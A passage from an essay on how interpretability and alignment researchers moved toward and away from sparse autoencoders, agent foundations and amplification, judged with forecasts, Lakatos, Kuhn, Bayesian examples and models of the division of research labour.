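| Fine-tuning a model through its SAE, better than standard cheap methods | 20% | No |
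| Showing that a model loses unforeseen abilities while the SAE is running | 20% | No |
| Detecting unusual inputs by their high reconstruction error | 15% | No |
| Adversarial training that perturbs SAE features | 10% | No |
| Finding and fixing a new fault that was not in the SAE's training data | 5% | No |
| Making arbitrary edits that nobody had picked to suit the SAE | 5% | No |

Casper had said beforehand that the first three would not show SAEs to be competitive with other techniques. For most of the rest, he named a rival method that the SAE would have to match or beat.

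For each item with probability *p*, he gave the paper 1 − *p* points if it contained the item and −*p* if it didn't. The total was −0.74, and he concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations. This score is the number of items that came true minus the number he expected, or 3 − 3.74, so it measures how much the paper achieved by his standards rather than how accurate his forecasts were. His forecasts were very accurate, since everything he thought more likely than not happened and nothing else did.

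The shortfall is weak evidence. If the items were independent, his own probabilities implied about a one in three chance that none of the last seven would appear, and by his account two of those seven would not have been interpretability anyway. The list is more valuable as a record, written before he knew the outcome, of what would have impressed a well-informed critic.

One commenter asked whether the paper's steering examples already counted as a practical task. Casper replied that Anthropic had chosen the edits after seeing which features the SAE found, and had not compared them with other ways of editing a model. He would have preferred a list of edits fixed in advance. Another commenter thought it was important to learn whether the method worked on large models at all, and noted that outsiders could run many of the missing experiments but not that one. This is a fair defence of the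 paper, but it does not justify treating the paper as proof that SAEs were useful.

A forecast about "the next paper" also depends on how a company divides its results between papers. The prediction market on Manifold avoided this because its question was whether people would achieve at least eight of the ten items by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. The market's creator presumed the answer was no, waited briefly for objections, and resolved it that way. However, reaching eight required at least five of the seven difficult items, so one or two of those could have happened without changing the outcome.

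### A central claim or one implementation

A method can fail because the idea behind it is wrong or because someone implemented it badly. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, writing around 1970, described a research programme as a hard core of claims its members hold on to, surrounded by assumptions they adjust when an experiment fails. He saw nothing wrong with these adjustments, and called a programme progressive if they led to new predictions, some of which came true, and degenerating if they only explained away the latest failure.

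For SAEs, the core is roughly that models represent concepts as directions and that a sparse dictionary can recover them. Researchers can adjust the penalty, the dictionary's size and the training data. When the original penalty turned out to shrink feature activations, they replaced it and got better reconstructions. But according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reconstruction may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about, so the new penalty looks more like a repair than progress in Lakatos's sense. The Matryoshka SAE, which makes a small change to the training objective, is a more hopeful case. Smith and colleagues credited it with substantial progress on feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate whenever a more specific one covers the same input.

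Marks doubted that the DeepMind test addressed the core at all. He thought that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce better classifiers. He saw the test as one of a different hypothesis, that a classifier generalises better if it depends on only a few sensible concepts. Nanda replied that he could have accepted SAEs coming a close second, but the size of the gap suggested that they had not found the right concepts. He added that a growing list of technical faults had counted against SAEs.

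Many people had hoped that SAEs would lead to a complete and accurate inventory of what a model represents, and Marks conceded that those people had a big update to make. He had never shared that hope, because he thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. The two therefore disagreed less about the results than about which claim about SAEs had been central. There may be no single answer, because people adopted the method for different reasons.

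### Kuhn's paradigms and interpretability

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) offers another way to think about accumulating faults. In periods of what Kuhn called normal science, researchers share a paradigm, which is a set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. They use it to solve puzzles and set aside results that don't fit. When enough of these anomalies accumulate, researchers begin to question the paradigm's foundations. This crisis ends when most of them accept a new paradigm.

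Lee Sharkey, who helped bring sparse dictionaries into interpretability in 2022, applied this scheme to the field in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025). He argues that interpretability took its paradigm from neuroscience and has had two smaller waves within it. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers could contribute just by showing that a network contained readable structure. Neurons that responded to several unrelated concepts were the anomaly that ended this wave. The second wave began with work on superposition in 2022 and took the SAE feature as its basic unit.

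By June 2025 Sharkey thought the second wave was in crisis, and he called the DeepMind result the straw that broke the camel's back. Most of the anomalies he lists are problems with SAEs themselves. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. Small dictionaries miss features, and the features in larger ones turn out to be divisible. The theory does not explain the geometric arrangement of features. These problems bear on the central claim more directly than the jailbreak test does, and they help explain why one disappointing experiment had such an effect.

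Sharkey calls his account subjective, and he has a stake in it because his own team works on parameter decomposition, the possible third wave he describes. This method splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts that each do one job. He says it is not yet scalable or robust enough to show that it solves the problems. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* takes the opposite view of the field. It points to a thought experiment in which researchers apply standard neuroscience techniques to a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely, and fail to discover how it works. If interpretability is still at a similarly early stage, SAEs were an early guess and their failure shows little about what a mature field could do.

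Kuhn's scheme also draws attention to changes in the standards a field uses to judge its work. SAEs had succeeded by the standard most people used in 2023, which was whether people could understand the features, but they mostly failed by the 2025 standard, which was whether they beat a baseline. A field can make any agenda look refuted by changing its standard. In this case, the later standard had been proposed before 2025. Casper asked for competitive applications in 2024 and cited critics who had been asking for them since 2016.

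### Would the opposite result have mattered?

A result caused a decision only if people would have decided differently without it. Smith and colleagues wrote that if SAEs had beaten the linear probe, or come close while doing something clearly different, they would have taken that as a sign that SAEs deserved more work. This is the right kind of statement, but the team published it together with the results, and people tend to be generous when describing what they would have done. A budget announced before the experiment and made to depend on its result would be better evidence.

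Probabilities make the test more precise. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a method is useful. The method then beats a weak baseline. Imagine that this was 90% likely if the method is useful and 70% likely if it isn't, because almost anything beats a weak baseline. By Bayes' rule, the new belief is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 56%.

The method then loses to a strong baseline. Imagine that this was 20% likely if the method is useful and 80% likely if it isn't:

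(0.56 × 0.2) / (0.56 × 0.2 + 0.44 × 0.8) ≈ 24%.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why one careful negative result can outweigh several successes. With these numbers, it takes between five and six independent wins against weak baselines to offset one loss to a strong baseline.

The researcher can also work out in advance how much each possible result would change the belief. A win against the strong baseline would have raised it to 84%, so either outcome of that comparison should affect anyone's plans. A failure against the weak baseline would have lowered the belief from 50% to 25%, while the success raised it by only six points.

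Unpublished failures make a success even weaker evidence. Suppose three groups test the method against the weak baseline and publish only successes. The chance that at least one group succeeds is 99.9% if the method is useful and 97.3% if it isn't. Learning that someone has succeeded then raises the probability that the method is useful from 50% to less than 51%.

The example also shows why Marks and Nanda disagree. Someone who agrees with Marks might think an SAE had a 60% chance of losing to the linear probe even if SAEs are useful for other things. If we use 60% instead of 20%, the loss lowers the belief only from 56% to 49%. Two people can therefore accept the same experiment, reason correctly and still disagree about whether to change direction.

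### Why belief and effort can move separately

Even if researchers agreed on how promising each agenda was, they shouldn't all work on the most promising one. Suppose that if an agenda is sound, each researcher on it has an independent 2% chance of making the breakthrough it needs. Agenda A has a 56% chance of being sound and 100 people. Agenda B has a 24% chance and ten people. One more researcher adds

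0.56 × 0.98¹⁰⁰ × 0.02 ≈ 0.15 percentage points

to the chance of a breakthrough in A, because someone else will probably make it anyway. In B, the same person adds 0.24 × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.02 ≈ 0.39 points, over two and a half times as much. The best division of these 110 people would put about 76 on A and 34 on B.

A researcher can leave one agenda for another while still believing that the first is more likely to work, so such a move is not evidence that the first has failed. Smith and colleagues were partly making this kind of claim when they speculated that the field had "somewhat over invested" in SAEs. They also wrote that future SAE work was valuable and that they were not committing to giving it up.

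The calculation omits how colleagues help each other. The tenth researcher on an agenda may be worth more than the second, because by then there are tools, mentors and someone to check the work. Crowding lowers the value of another researcher only after an agenda reaches that stage, and agent foundations may never have reached it.

Philosophers have asked whether scientists would divide themselves sensibly among competing theories without anyone directing them. Kitcher (1990) argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that a desire for credit can help. Scientists who cared only about truth would all choose the most likely theory, while those who want credit see a better chance of it in a plausible theory that few others are pursuing. *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* compares this to a market.

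Kitcher's argument assumes that scientists know how many others are working on each theory and how likely each theory is to succeed. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, drawing on its author's work with Ryan Muldoon, reports that slightly weakening two key assumptions completely changes the models' behaviour. Incentives can also push the other way. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2022) cites a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers have strong reasons to join the dominant technology, even though everyone would benefit if some kept working on an alternative. Alignment probably resembles Acemoglu's case more than Kitcher's, because a newcomer needs a mentor and a grant long before credit for a discovery matters.

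*Diversity and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2013) reviews models by several theorists, including Kevin Zollman. In Zollman's simulations, groups of scientists who all see each other's results agree sooner but are more likely to agree on the worse option. His example is stomach ulcers. A large 1954 study found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right.

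Researchers can abandon a method in response to real evidence and still leave in greater numbers than the evidence justifies. If a good method fails its first test 30% of the time and everyone stops after hearing about one failure, the field loses the method 30% of the time. If three groups each finish an independent test before hearing the others' results, all three tests fail only 2.7% of the time. Alignment researchers read the same forums and often know each other, so a prominent negative result can reach most of the people working on a method within days.

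### Why conceptual work is harder to score

Most of these tests require an experiment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay about automating alignment research, distinguishes three kinds of work by how people evaluate it. In the kind that is easiest to evaluate, they check whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what it predicts and whether the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, they can't rely on experiments or formal proof, so they have to judge the work by thinking about it. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

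Agent foundations combines the last two kinds, because people can check its proofs but have to judge by argument whether the theorems matter for real AI systems. There is no baseline for measuring progress in understanding agency, and a forecaster would struggle to say what should have happened by a given date. People can still ask whether a theory solves the problems its authors set out to solve and whether others find its concepts useful, though the answers depend partly on taste.

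When people can't judge work directly, they often judge whoever produced it. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation and discusses it mainly as a way to decide whether to trust an AI's research. One can test the AI on questions with known answers and ask how it is likely to behave on questions without them. For people, this usually means going by reputation, so prestige probably counts most in the agendas where the work is hardest to check.

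Slow progress is also hard to interpret. Klinger and colleagues quote the AI researcher Joshua Tenenbaum, who takes inspiration from the history of backpropagation, the method used to train neural networks. For decades it was interesting mathematics with little practical use, until computers became fast enough. Lakatos would have called neural networks a degenerating programme for part of that time. But people remember backpropagation because it succeeded, and most theories that go unused for twenty years remain unused.

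### Verdicts on four shifts

The table applies the tests to four shifts. The percentages are rough estimates of how likely each verdict is to survive better records.

| Test | Away from agent foundations | Away from amplification | Towards SAEs | Away from SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did people move after the result? | No single result; attention moved by 2018, before MIRI gave up | Partly; Christiano's doubts came before the human experiments | Yes, mostly after the 2023 papers | Mostly yes |
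| Did the best-informed move first? | No, MIRI was among the last | Yes, Christiano | Yes, but they were the inventors | Yes, among SAE researchers |
| Strong baseline? | None exists | One person working alone did better than a relay, in a small trial | Rarely | Yes |
| Prediction dated in advance? | No clear one | No clear one | Yes; Casper's practical items did not appear | Not published in advance, though the DeepMind team reported being wrong |
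| Central claim or implementation? | Neither; mostly speed and relevance | Arguments reached the central claim, experiments did not | Showed readable features, not usefulness | Disputed |
| Would the opposite result have changed plans? | Faster progress might have kept MIRI's team | Probably for Ought, less so for Christiano | Probably; unreadable features would have ended it | Probably |
| Verdict | Followed evidence about AI progress, not about the theory | Followed arguments more than experiments | Evidence justified interest, but not a rush | Followed the evidence on usefulness |
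| Confidence | 60% | 65% | 75% | 85% |

The verdict on agent foundations is the least certain because two groups moved at different times. Most of the field went to machine learning while MIRI was still hopeful, so they can't have been responding to MIRI's later pessimism. They may have been responding to the success of deep learning, which was evidence against the agenda's relevance, or they may just have wanted quicker results. Interviews with people who chose their topics between 2016 and 2018 would help distinguish these motives, and could easily overturn the verdict.

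Christiano's departure from amplification passes the test of who moved first but does badly on most of the other tests, which were designed for experiments. He based his decision on arguments that he published for others to criticise, which is a respectable way to change one's mind. If other people lost interest because they took Ought's small trials as a refutation, that is harder to defend. Evidence that most of them had followed Christiano's arguments would raise confidence that the wider shift was justified.

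The early SAE papers contained a surprising result about a problem that had blocked the field for years, so it made sense for many people to try the method. Even the sceptic who opens *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a discussion from December 2023, called the dictionary-learning results a positive update, though they doubted the field was close to being useful. But following the evidence did not require so many people to join before anyone had run a strong comparison. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga attributes much of the method's popularity to Nanda's charisma and the number of excitable young people he was mentoring. That is one observer's impression, but it fits what is known about how beginners chose their projects.

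The move away from SAEs is the shift best supported by evidence. Several groups, including some researchers who wanted the method to succeed, tested it on different tasks and compared it with simple methods that worked well. Their results count against the claim that SAEs would be broadly more useful than simpler tools, but not against using them for exploratory work, which people have continued to do. A June contribution to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described SAEs as "a valuable tool" and proposed a new version that averages activations over a whole turn of conversation. If most researchers had dropped SAEs completely after the spring of 2025, Zollman's worry about agreeing too fast would apply to them.
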